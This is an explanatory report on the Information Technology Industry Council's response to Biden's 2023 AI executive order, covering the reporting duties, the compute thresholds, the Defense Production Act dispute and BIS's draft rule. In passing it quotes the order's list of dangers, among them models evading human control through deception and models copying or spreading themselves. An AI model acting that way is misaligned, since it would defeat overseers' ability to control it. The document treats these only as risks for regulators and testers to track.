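# The Information Technology Industry Council's response to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI

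## ITI and what the order required of AI developers

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) is a trade association of technology companies, founded in 1916 and based in Washington, D.C. It lobbies governments on technology policy. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" artificial intelligence (AI), which, among other things, required developers of the most powerful AI models to report to the federal government. ITI supported much of the order but questioned the use of computing power to determine who had to report and the use of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 national-defense law, as the legal basis for the reporting requirements. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

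In *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, a written statement to senators, ITI's president and chief executive, Jason Oxman (2023), described members in hardware, software, digital services, semiconductors, network equipment, cybersecurity and the internet industry. By June 2026 ITI had 80 members, including chipmakers, leading AI laboratories, cloud providers and application developers, according to Flynn (2026), *AI and the American Dream*, a senior vice president's testimony to the Senate banking committee. Telecomlive's *AI safeguards*, a 2026 news item, lists Nvidia, Amazon, Apple and OpenAI as members. These companies have different stakes in a rule about large models, because some train the models, some sell the chips or rent out the machines, and many only build products on models that another company has trained.

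### ITI's position before the order

Oxman's statement is dated 1 November 2023, two days after the signing, but does not mention the order. It restates positions ITI had published over the previous two years in a guide to foundation models (large models, trained on broad data, that other companies adapt to many purposes), principles on transparency, testimony to a Senate subcommittee and a letter to two senators about risk management.

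The central request was for Congress to regulate risky uses of AI rather than whole classes of technology or whole sectors of the economy. Oxman proposed that "high-impact" AI should cover uses in which a system's decision could cause harm, materially affect access to goods and services, or put fundamental rights at significant risk. The suggested definition for critical infrastructure was narrower, covering only AI that serves as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. It would include a system that keeps the grid from failing but not a power company's scheduling software.

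ITI also wanted lawmakers to start with existing law. Seven weeks before the order, its executive vice president of policy had told a Senate subcommittee that new legislation made sense only where no existing law adequately addressed a specific harm. Strayer (2023), in *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, pointed to copyright, consumer protection, product liability and civil rights law as existing tools, and said privacy was the gap that required a new federal statute. Oxman added the Food and Drug Administration's review of medical devices that contain AI and bank supervisors' guidance on the risks of financial models as examples of regulators at work.

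Both men recommended the AI Risk Management Framework as the starting point. This is voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, on how an organization should identify and manage the risks of its AI systems. ITI contributed to it by answering NIST's first request for information in September 2021 (ITI, 2021) and later commenting on the second draft.

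ITI asked for separate duties for developers, who build a model, and deployers, who decide what it is for and put it into operation. A hospital or a bank is a typical deployer. Oxman argued that the developer can best document what the model can and cannot do, because it chooses the training data and runs the tests. But the developer often doesn't know specifically how the model will be used, so the deployer is better placed to assess the risks of that use.

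The order's reporting duties were consistent with only some of ITI's positions. They depended on the size of a training run, so they applied before anyone had put the model to a use, which fits poorly with ITI's first principle. But the reports dealt largely with testing and security, and Oxman's scheme made developers responsible for testing. Strayer had warned against any transparency rule that forced companies to hand over source code or sensitive intellectual property, and the order did not list source code among the things to report. He had also warned that developers could easily move away from countries with stifling rules because the cost of computing for AI training was falling by an estimated 70 percent a year.

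### The order in outline

Most of the order instructed federal agencies. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the official text in the Federal Register, opens with eight principles: safety and security, innovation and competition, support for workers, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad. It then sets deadlines for particular agencies. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for safe development and testing, including a generative AI companion to its risk framework. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to work that framework into safety guidance for critical infrastructure, with later steps toward making parts of the guidance mandatory. ITI had been asking for something close to this reliance on NIST, though it had not asked for mandatory guidance.

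Section 4.2, by contrast, placed compulsory duties on private companies. On the day of the signing, Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* described the order as codifying voluntary commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made at the White House in July. It also reported that NIST would set the standard for tests that companies "must undertake" before releasing AI systems. The order's wording is weaker, directing NIST to issue guidelines and developers to report results. Section 4.2 did not create a licensing requirement or give any official the power to stop a release.

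### Who had to report, and what

Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose two sets of reporting requirements.

One fell on companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model", the order's term for a large general-purpose model capable of tasks that pose serious risks to security or public safety. These companies had to keep the federal government informed, on a continuing basis, about:

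- current and planned training, including the physical and digital security that protects the training process from sophisticated attackers;
- who owns and holds the model's weights, the numerical values that determine its outputs, and how the company protects them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and what the company has done in response.

The red-team tests were to follow guidance that NIST had not yet written. Until it did, a company had to report any red-team results it had on four dangers: help for non-state actors in developing or using biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself.

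The other set of duties covered large computing clusters, meaning many linked machines in one data center that can train a model together. Any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. This set required less information than the first but applied more widely, and could cover a cloud company that never trained a model of its own.

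The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that ran the collection, sent its first mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The order set no schedule for later reports, and BIS proposed one that September. Under the draft rule, in the Federal Register (2024), companies would notify BIS every quarter of any qualifying training run or cluster, including those planned for the next six months. BIS would then send detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. After a notification, a company with nothing further to report would have to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

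BIS estimated that reporting would take a total of 5,000 hours a year and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. If all 15 reported, each would spend about 330 hours a year. Few ITI members can therefore have had a direct duty to report, though others may have felt the effects.

Sections 4.2(c) and (d) also told the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign person who rented their computing power to train a large AI model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Foreign resellers of those services would have to verify their customers' identities. These provisions rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, so arguments about the Defense Production Act do not apply to them.

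### The compute thresholds

Section 4.2(b) left it to the Secretary of Commerce to define which models and clusters counted, and to update the definition regularly. Until the secretary acted, these interim figures applied:

| Subject of the report | Computing power | Other condition |
|---|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10^26 operations in training | None |
| Model trained primarily on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training | None |
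| Computing cluster | Theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI | Machines in a single data center, connected by networking of over 100 gigabits per second |

An operation is one step of arithmetic on whole numbers or on floating-point numbers, which computers use for fractions. The figures for models count all the operations in a training run, however long it lasts, and the figure for clusters is a speed in operations per second.

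A cluster running at exactly the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. It would reach the biological threshold of 10^23 operations in 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes. Real training is slower because no run sustains a cluster's theoretical maximum, which is what the order counted. At 40 percent of the maximum, a plausible rate, the larger run would take about 29 days.

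A developer would not have had to report a cluster one-tenth as fast. That cluster could still perform 10^26 operations in about 116 days at full speed, and the developer would have had to report on the model once its training exceeded that total.

In its 2024 draft, BIS kept the main thresholds of 10^26 and 10^20, raised the networking condition to 300 gigabits per second and moved the biological models to a separate survey. It also clarified that a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in training a neural network, would count as two operations, which the order had left open. BIS noted that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" at the time, so the duties were aimed mostly at the next generation of models.

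### Capability and compute

The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model has a different basis. Under section 3(k), in the Federal Register text, such a model is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters and is applicable across a wide range of contexts. It must also show, or be easy to modify so that it shows, high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national or economic security or to public health or safety. The order gives examples:

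- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically;
- evading human control through deception or obfuscation.

Safeguards that block users from these abilities do not take a model out of the definition.

The interim test in section 4.2(b) contains none of this, apart from the special case of biological data. It covers "any model" trained with more than the stated amount of computing. The word "potential" connects the two provisions. Companies had to report on *potential* dual-use foundation models, and until the secretary set other conditions, a model counted as a potential one if its training run was large enough. This was convenient because a developer can calculate the size of a training run from its plans, while nobody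 can test a model for dangerous abilities until it exists.

But a model can meet the compute threshold without meeting the definition, or the reverse. A harmless model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations was subject to reporting, while one trained with 5 × 10^25 was not, even if it could be of real help to someone making a weapon. The biological threshold fits the definition especially poorly. The interim rule covered any model trained mainly on genetic or protein sequences with more than 10^23 operations, though such a model might have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters and be useless outside biology.

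### The Defense Production Act

The order required the reports "in accordance with the Defense Production Act". Congress passed that law in September 1950, soon after the Korean War began, to give the president control over industry for military needs. *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, a report for Congress (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023), explains that four of the law's seven original parts lapsed in 1953. Under the remaining parts, the president can require companies to put defense contracts ahead of other customers' orders, or can pay to expand the production of critical goods. The AI order used neither power.

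The order drew on the Defense Production Act's power to demand information. It cites only the Act as a whole, but BIS's 2024 draft named section 705, which lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" as needed to administer the Act. That includes information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The section, titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code, sets a penalty of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both for willful failure to comply. It also bars officials from publishing information that a company has asked them to keep confidential, unless the president finds that secrecy would harm the national defense.

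BIS has long used section 705 to survey particular industries. In November 2026, for example, Newsroom America published an announcement that BIS and the Department of War would survey about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing, in defense production. The AI reporting requirement applied to far fewer companies, but it covered safety test results and had no end date. People came to disagree over whether section 705 authorizes such a requirement.

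## ITI's statements in the two weeks after the signing

On 14 November 2023, an ITI vice president testified to a House subcommittee, raising the group's own questions about the use of the Defense Production Act and its doubts about computing power as a sign of risk. No text of a statement by Oxman from the day of the signing has been found. Oxman wrote to the Senate two days after the signing, but about the legislation ITI wanted from Congress.

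### Oxman's statement to the Senate

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three other senators were holding a series of AI Insight Forums to educate members of Congress about the technology. The 1 November forum covered "high-impact" AI. Much of Oxman's submission repeated ITI's established positions on risky uses, existing law and the division of duties between developers and deployers.

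In a footnote, Oxman objected to the forum's terminology. He recommended that Congress legislate on the basis of "risk" rather than "impact", to match AI legislation nearing completion abroad. Companies that sell in several countries would then face more consistent rules. He also wanted future requirements to follow international consensus standards wherever possible, and the government to address only critical risks in specific uses.

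ITI could nevertheless accept quite strong regulation. Oxman wrote that the Food and Drug Administration was already regulating AI in medical devices effectively. The agency checks that the devices it reviews are safe and effective before release, and manufacturers must then track products on the market and report adverse events. These rules go well beyond the order's reporting requirements. But a medical device has a stated purpose, and Oxman was defending an existing system. He did not propose approval before release for other kinds of AI.

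ITI's objection to regulating whole classes of technology would apply fairly well to the order's reporting requirements, but Oxman did not make that connection in his statement, which came only two days after the order became public. The statement is good evidence of what ITI wanted from Congress, but it does not show what ITI thought of the order.

### Lang's testimony to the House

Courtney Lang, ITI's vice president of policy for trust, data and technology, addressed the order directly in *Written Testimony of Courtney Lang* (Lang, 2023), which she gave on ITI's behalf to the communications subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. She led ITI's AI policy work worldwide and ran its AI Futures Initiative, a group of technical and policy experts from member companies. Some member companies may therefore have helped shape the testimony, though Lang did not attribute any part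 of it to a particular company.

The hearing was about AI in communications, and most of the testimony concerned networks and cybersecurity. One example was using AI to adjust how a mobile network encodes its signals, which made radio spectrum use roughly 10 percent more efficient in early demonstrations. About one of the testimony's twelve pages falls under the heading of ITI's response to the order.

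#### What ITI supported

Lang began by saying that ITI was "supportive of the fact that the Administration attempted to balance" innovation and competition with accountability. The word "attempted" leaves open whether the administration succeeded. Lang added that the recent emphasis had been on accountability, with less attention to innovation.

She also favored the order's sector-by-sector approach, in which each agency examines the use of AI in the field it already oversees. She argued that agencies know their own fields and often have suitable powers. The Federal Communications Commission, for instance, can act against robocalls and robotexts under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. She wrote that the order advanced this approach "to some extent".

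Lang then picked out three provisions:

- The National AI Research Resource is a planned pool of shared computing power, data and other tools for researchers. The order told the National Science Foundation to start a pilot version within 90 days. Lang supported the pilot and also the CREATE AI Act, a bipartisan bill to establish the resource in law.
- The Departments of Defense and Homeland Security were to run a pilot program that used AI to find and fix vulnerabilities in critical government software. For Lang this demonstrated how AI can benefit cybersecurity.
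- The order recognized an American role in promoting responsible AI around the world, which she called "helpful".

The order's reporting requirements cover dual-use foundation models, and its definition of these models lists the automatic discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities among the dangers. Yet the software pilot depended on AI that could discover vulnerabilities. Both attackers and defenders can use this ability, which gives some support to ITI's view that the risk depends on the use, though Lang did not make this argument.

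Lang supported NIST's part in the order more warmly. ITI and its members were pleased that the order referred to the AI Risk Management Framework throughout, as they had earlier encouraged the administration to explore using the framework in federal contracts. Lang also welcomed NIST's new assignments, among them a secure software development framework for generative AI, guidance on evaluating and auditing AI systems, and guidelines for red-teaming foundation models. She called this work critical to putting risk management into practice and asked for more federal research funding to support it, because the methods for measuring a model's performance and risks still needed development.

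ITI therefore supported the development of the red-team tests while questioning a duty to give the government the results.

#### The questions about the Defense Production Act

Lang introduced the objections with "At the same time, we have questions regarding several of the areas". The first concerned the use of the Defense Production Act to place disclosure obligations directly on providers of dual-use foundation models and on owners, or potential owners, of computing clusters. Companies might have to give the government sensitive or proprietary information about their technology, she wrote, and the order left three things unclear:

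- who within the Commerce Department would collect the information;
- for what purpose;
- how the government would protect it.

All three are practical questions about how to handle information. Lang named the Act as a source of concern, but her explanation would apply almost equally to a disclosure duty under any other law. She did not argue that the Act gave the president no authority to demand the reports, or that a law written for defense production was the wrong one for AI.

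Lang's questions about the new requirement also fit ITI's earlier advice on transparency. In its 2022 principles, which Lang cited later in the testimony, ITI asked policymakers to consider the purpose and audience of a disclosure requirement.

They were reasonable questions in mid-November 2023. The order assigned the task to the Secretary of Commerce without naming an office, and companies did not receive the first survey from BIS until late January. The order was clearer about the purpose of the reports than Lang's wording suggests. According to the Federal Register text, they were to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure. That purpose is very broad, and a company could not learn from it what officials would do with a particular test result.

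#### The doubt about compute

Lang's second objection, headed "Equating Compute Power with Risk", was that the order's definition of dual-use foundation models and the obligations it placed on them suggested that models above a certain level of compute were riskier than others. She wrote that it was "not clear to us that compute power is necessarily an indicator of risk". She urged the Commerce Department, which was to set the technical conditions, to specify the risks that the obligations were meant to address.

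Lang's account does not distinguish the order's definition, which is based on capabilities, from its interim compute test. The practical complaint still holds, because that test determined who had to report.

The word "necessarily" makes Lang's claim narrow enough that someone could agree with it and still accept that more compute often goes with more dangerous capabilities. She did not propose a higher threshold or a different measure, and she gave no example of a small model that was dangerous or a large one that was harmless.

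In her testimony, she also restated ITI's preference for rules aimed at the riskiest uses. She said policymakers should identify concrete risks, with evidence, before imposing obligations.

Lang also gave an example of how developers and deployers should divide their duties. When a cybersecurity company builds a product on another firm's model, the model's developer should tell the company about the model's capabilities, limitations and known risks, and what has been done about them. Much of this resembles what the order asked developers to report to the government, but in Lang's example the information goes to a business customer that needs it to use the model safely.

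#### How strong the objections were

Both objections were mild, and Lang presented them as issues still to be resolved in an order that ITI broadly supported. Lang did not ask President Biden to withdraw the reporting requirements or Congress to overturn them. The request about compute went to the Commerce Department, which already had the power to change the thresholds, and Lang asked only for answers to the questions about the Act. Republicans controlled the House at the time, so some members would probably have been sympathetic to a witness who attacked a Democratic president's order.

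ITI had practical reasons for restraint. It wanted the research resource and NIST's work to go ahead, and the Commerce Department, which contains NIST, would also write the reporting rules. But Lang did not explain the tone, and ITI may have had no stronger view two weeks after the signing.

### Other trade groups

Several other associations had responded on or around 30 October, and their statements ranged from praise to rejection. TechNet, a network of technology executives, issued its statement before President Biden signed the order. Its president, Linda Moore, predicted that the order would strengthen American leadership in AI. She welcomed its measures on worker training, skilled immigration, cyber defense and the National AI Research Resource, and raised no objections. BSA, which represents makers of business software, was pleased that the order adopted its recommendation to identify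 how civil rights laws can prevent discrimination in the use of AI.

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) came closest to ITI's position. Paul Lekas, a senior vice president, offered "top level support" and praised the research pilot and the call for a federal privacy law. He was also pleased that the order's review of foundation models focused on national security, economic security, and public health and safety. But in his view the requirements on private companies were "not well calibrated to those risks" and would impede innovation. ITI and SIIA both had doubts about this part of the order, but Lang asked what the risks were, while Lekas accepted that the order aimed at the right ones. Lekas's criticism was still firmer than Lang's because he predicted that the requirements would do harm.

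The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses in every industry, also had mixed views. In the Chamber's *AI EO Timeline* (2023), Tom Quaadman, an executive vice president, described the order as a step toward a risk-based framework but said "more work needs to be done". His main complaint was that agencies had many short, overlapping deadlines, which could leave businesses too little time to comment and lead to badly informed rules.

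Quaadman also told agencies to respect the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court expects clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political significance. This legal warning was more pointed than anything in Lang's testimony, but Quaadman directed it at agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and did not mention the Commerce Department's use of the Defense Production Act. The next day, the White House (2023) published a collection of favorable reactions that quoted Quaadman's praise and left out the criticism. It did not include ITI.

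NetChoice, an association of internet companies, rejected the order altogether. In *Biden Releases AI Red Tape Wishlist in New Executive Order*, its vice president Carl Szabo called the order a "back-door regulatory scheme" that used concerns about AI to expand presidential power over the economy. Szabo argued, as ITI often had, that many existing regulations already govern AI. He accused President Biden of ignoring that principle, which Lang credited the order with following to some extent. He also warned that bureaucrats could shut down any investment in AI "at the whims of government". There was little basis for this fear in section 4.2, which gave no official the power to stop a model's release.

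TechNet, SIIA, the Chamber and NetChoice did not mention the Defense Production Act or the compute thresholds in these statements. Lang was more specific, though she had two more weeks with the 111-page document. *Tech groups push back on Biden AI executive order* (FedScoop, 2023) quotes Tom Romanoff of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, as saying that trade groups' complaints about breadth and innovation were "not surprising". His remark fits NetChoice's statement better than it fits Lang's questions, which officials could answer one by one.

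The groups' positions also do not divide the industry neatly. Axios' *Biden signs AI executive order, sparking agency work* (2023) reported that Meta, Google and Amazon belonged both to NetChoice and to groups that had welcomed the order. In their own statements, the companies were much more polite than Szabo. Fox Business' *Big tech, trade groups react to Biden's AI executive order* quoted an Amazon spokesperson who promised to help government customers carry out the order, and Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, who was confident that the company's existing practices would align with the order's principles. A company that belongs to several associations can let one criticize the order while another praises it, or may just disagree with some of what they publish. Lang's "we" likewise meant ITI as a body, and the testimony does not show which members shared her doubts.

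## How the objections to the compute threshold and the Defense Production Act hold up

Supporters of compute thresholds largely share Lang's doubt about them. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk". More compute usually lowers a model's loss, the measure of its errors in training. Lower loss usually goes with greater abilities, and greater abilities with greater risk. These links are loose, so nobody can judge how dangerous a model is from the size of its training run alone. Lang and the supporters disagree about what a government should do with such a rough measure.

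### Why compute can mislead

Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, told BIS that the compute needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations two years later using about 1.25 × 10^25, and would not have had to report the new model under the order.

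Refinements after the main training run have a similar effect. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that they can improve a model by the same amount as using 5 to 20 times more training compute. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year, so an increase of that size would take roughly one to two years.

A small model can also be more dangerous than a large one. For this reason, the Center for Data Innovation asked BIS to set thresholds for performance instead of compute in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024). The order partly allowed for such models by setting a lower threshold for biological data, but it had no equivalent for a small model that was good at, say, hacking.

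The newest problem is that the threshold counts only training compute, and a finished model can often do better if it reasons for longer or produces many answers and picks the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the hypothetical example of an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in a model that computes much more on each question. In that case, a developer could build a model with the same ability and stay far below the threshold.

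*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, might benefit little from 100,000 times more computation, because the gains level off until researchers find new methods. It still treats inference scaling as a serious threat to training-compute thresholds.

The threshold could not easily include the computation used to run a model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and the compute used to run the model. With equal weights, a model trained with a hundredth of the compute would get the same score if it used a hundred times as much to answer. The score would then depend on how customers used the model, which the developer may not know when training begins. This gives some support to ITI's general preference for regulating uses, though Lang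 did not raise the point.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker goes further than most critics, concluding that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

### Why governments use it anyway

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker pays too little attention to what a threshold is for. They want it used only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Tests of each model's abilities should then determine what safety measures it needs.

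Compute suits that job partly because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model's design. A developer who cuts compute to avoid the rule will also generally get a weaker model if the algorithms stay the same, but might be able to lower the model's score on a particular benchmark without losing much capability.

The threshold also spares small developers. One of Nvidia's A100 chips, a standard processor for AI training, performs at most about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. About 10,000 of these chips would have to run at top speed for a year to reach 10^26 operations. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing alone would cost around $70 million, on optimistic assumptions about the price of renting newer chips.

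They also argue that a government should attach only light duties to a crude measure. They found the order mostly sound by this standard, because crossing the threshold led only to a duty to report. Lang was right that compute is not "necessarily" an indicator of risk, but this is a fairly weak objection to a duty to report, though it would be a strong one to a ban. The performance thresholds that the Center for Data Innovation preferred could not have covered planned training runs.

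A fixed threshold does go out of date, however. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 81 models will exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. BIS had estimated in 2024 that no more than 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters. Those figures count different things, but the number covered is clearly rising. As compute gets cheaper, the same threshold covers more ordinary models, and as algorithms improve, more of the capable ones fall below it. Heim and Koessler accept that regulators may have reason to raise or lower it. The order told the Commerce Department to keep its thresholds up to date, which answers part of the criticism, provided that officials do so.

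California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, and New York's RAISE Act both kept the order's threshold, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations. SB 53 also reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which protects small companies more directly than a compute threshold can. The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold and presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk".

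These rules differ in one respect from the advice of Heim and Koessler, who would count only the main training run because later fine-tuning usually adds about 1 percent more compute and many other companies may fine-tune the same model. SB 53 counts fine-tuning by the developer, as BIS's draft rule did. Neither approach counts the computation done when people use the model. Ansari still considered training compute a useful pre-screen in September 2026, so long as governments do not rely on it alone.

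### The campaign against the use of the Defense Production Act

Most of the public opposition in the months after Lang's testimony concerned the Defense Production Act and went well beyond her questions about how officials would handle information. In December 2023, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called President Biden's use of the Act inconsistent. According to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023), she complained that he had used it for AI but not to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor production.

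Chatterjee and Bordelon (2024) reported in the Politico article *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* that by late January, Senator Ted Cruz's staff were looking at changes to the Act that would weaken the order, and that Senator John Thune was working with him and other Republicans. The Act was due for renewal in 2025, which gave them an opportunity to change it. Senator Mike Rounds, who had worked with Schumer on AI legislation, said there was no national emergency over AI. Szabo of NetChoice called the order a "clear violation of executive authority" and expected the courts to reject it. The article does not mention ITI.

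On 26 January, the day BIS sent out its first survey, Americans for Prosperity (2024), an advocacy group founded by the Koch brothers, announced that its foundation was suing for records of why the administration had used the Act. A suit for records could not have settled whether the order was lawful, and no court had ruled on that question when President Trump revoked the order a year later.

Twenty state attorneys general also objected in a letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. They argued that the Defense Production Act lets the government promote production but not regulate a new technology. Fox News reported that Sean Reyes of Utah led the effort.

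### Whether the Act allowed the reports

The House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), the record of a March hearing, contains a fuller version of this argument. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technology, told members that nothing threatened the country's ability to supply AI, and that reports to the government would not increase the supply. He added that the Act could not be used to bypass Congress, which was then considering 28 bills on AI.

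President Biden's order relied on section 705 of the Act, the power to demand information, and did not direct production, so Chilson's points about supply don't settle the matter. Representative Tim Burchett, a Republican, asked whether anyone had used the Act to extract information rather than encourage production. Chilson and another critic, Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, both said they knew of no earlier case.

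The administration could point to many earlier industry surveys by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) as precedent for the AI reporting requirement. For example, BIS had recently surveyed semiconductor companies, according to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS proposes new reporting requirements for advanced AI models and computing clusters*. Its surveys typically ask about employment, finances, supply chains and research, often at the request of the armed services or another agency. A Commerce Department spokesperson told Politico that the AI requirement was an "information-gathering exercise" about a limited set of advanced models.

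*Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025) makes a better legal argument against the order. Mehra, a Yale law student writing for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, accepts that section 705 is broad. But the section allows the president to demand information only to enforce or administer the Act, so the reports must serve one of the Act's purposes. Mehra interprets these purposes as supplying and protecting things the country needs for its defense, usually in a crisis or a foreseeable emergency. Past presidents used the Act for minerals, synthetic fuel and ventilators. AI was not in short supply, and Mehra thinks the reports would be more useful for planning future regulation than for defense.

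Mehra also cites *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court looked for a clear "nexus", or connection, between a presidential order and the purposes of the law behind it. The president would need to show more than that the reports might do some good.

Mehra's case is weaker because it relies partly on the order's general aims, such as labeling AI content and preventing discrimination, while section 4.2 had a narrower purpose that included national defense. Mehra also thought courts would probably defer to a president who required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, a requirement fairly close to section 4.2's.

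In the administration's brief initial defense, Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, said President Biden had used the Act "because there is — no kidding — a national security concern." Hammond (2023), in testimony to the House Oversight Committee, also thought using the Act was warranted, though controversial, if the models posed a genuine risk to national security. At the March hearing, the senior Democrat, Gerald Connolly, argued instead that the president had to act because Congress was not passing anything. This may explain why President Biden acted alone, but Congress's inaction could not give him legal authority.

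BIS gave a much more detailed justification in the draft rule it published in the Federal Register (2024) that September. Makers of military equipment, intelligence sensors and cybersecurity software were already using AI, it argued, and would need the most capable models to stay competitive. The government therefore had to know:

- how many companies were building such models, and whether it should encourage more development;
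- whether the models were reliable enough for defense products, where an accident could kill someone;
- how well companies protected them from cyberattack;
- what dangerous abilities the models had, in case an adversary used them.

This provides most of the connection Mehra found missing. The Act defines national defense to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, so even the reports on biological weapons and software vulnerabilities fit fairly well.

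The reporting requirements probably had a legal basis in section 705, but the limits of that power are unclear. This is a more serious objection than the claim that the Act deals only with production. By BIS's reasoning, the government could demand continuing reports from almost any industry whose products the military might need. When the subcommittee's chair, Nancy Mace, asked whether a president could do the same to other emerging technologies, Chilson replied that the order offered "no limiting principle".

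### The rule BIS proposed

The draft would have applied to American citizens, permanent residents and organizations, including their foreign branches, and to anyone in the United States. A university or research center could count as a company if it exceeded the thresholds.

Notifications would be due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. A company would have 14 days to correct an incomplete notification or incomplete answers, and 7 days to respond to a request for clarification, though it could ask for more time. BIS's questions had to cover the subjects listed in the order, but the draft allowed BIS to ask about others.

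The draft required faster networking than the order did, which would have excluded some clusters. But it also left out the order's condition that the machines be in a single data center. Developers increasingly link several sites together, so this could have brought in clusters that the order did not cover. BIS also specified that a cluster's speed should be measured without "sparsity", a technique in which chips skip calculations involving zeros and so appear to run faster.

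The draft answered a good part of what Lang had asked ten months earlier:

| Lang's question | BIS's answer | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Who collects the information? | BIS, as part of its surveys of defense industries | Which other agencies would see it |
| For what purpose? | To judge whether the defense industry can obtain and rely on advanced AI, and to prepare for its use by adversaries | What officials would do about a worrying test result |
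| How will the government protect it? | By treating all of it as confidential under section 705 | How BIS would store it |

BIS acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it, but under the draft, companies would send their notifications by email.

### The comments on the rule

Comments were due on 11 October 2024, and ITI is not known to have filed one. Three other trade groups commented on their own behalf, and some of their views resemble Lang's.

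SIIA (2024) objected to emailing sensitive information about AI models. It pointed out that encrypting an attachment and sending the password in another email does not help much if an intruder gets into the inbox. It suggested something like the secure portal that the government's cybersecurity agency uses for software companies. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2024), also wanted a safer method than email. Both groups and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked BIS to make clear that nobody could obtain the reports through a freedom-of-information request.

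Lang's question about protection was reasonable, and it held up best of the objections. At the March hearing, Mace had noted that hackers got into Raimondo's own email account in 2023. She also cited a warning from John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution that a list of large computing clusters could become a target list for foreign governments.

The groups' complaints about workload are harder to assess, because all three said that BIS had underestimated the time needed but none offered its own figure. BIS's estimate comes to about two months of one employee's time a year at each company. Even ten times that would be less than two full-time jobs, at companies that could afford a training run costing tens of millions of dollars. The Chamber explained that a report would need input from computing, modeling, testing, business and legal teams, which makes a higher estimate believable.

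SIIA and CCIA asked for reports once or twice a year, and the Chamber for annual ones. MIRI supported quarterly reports and thought anything less frequent than every six months would be insufficient. It also wanted companies to report an unplanned large training run promptly, perhaps within a week. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, likewise warned in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that a quarterly schedule might miss sudden breakthroughs, and proposed a way for individual employees and outsiders to report voluntarily. At least MIRI, SIIA and CCIA could have compromised on reports every six months.

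SIIA's comment also gives some idea of what BIS was asking companies. SIIA wanted the questionnaire to focus less on when a company would "pause" development and more on whether the right safety measures were in place. It also thought BIS overestimated the role of outside evaluators, who are not usually in a position to decide whether a model is fit for release.

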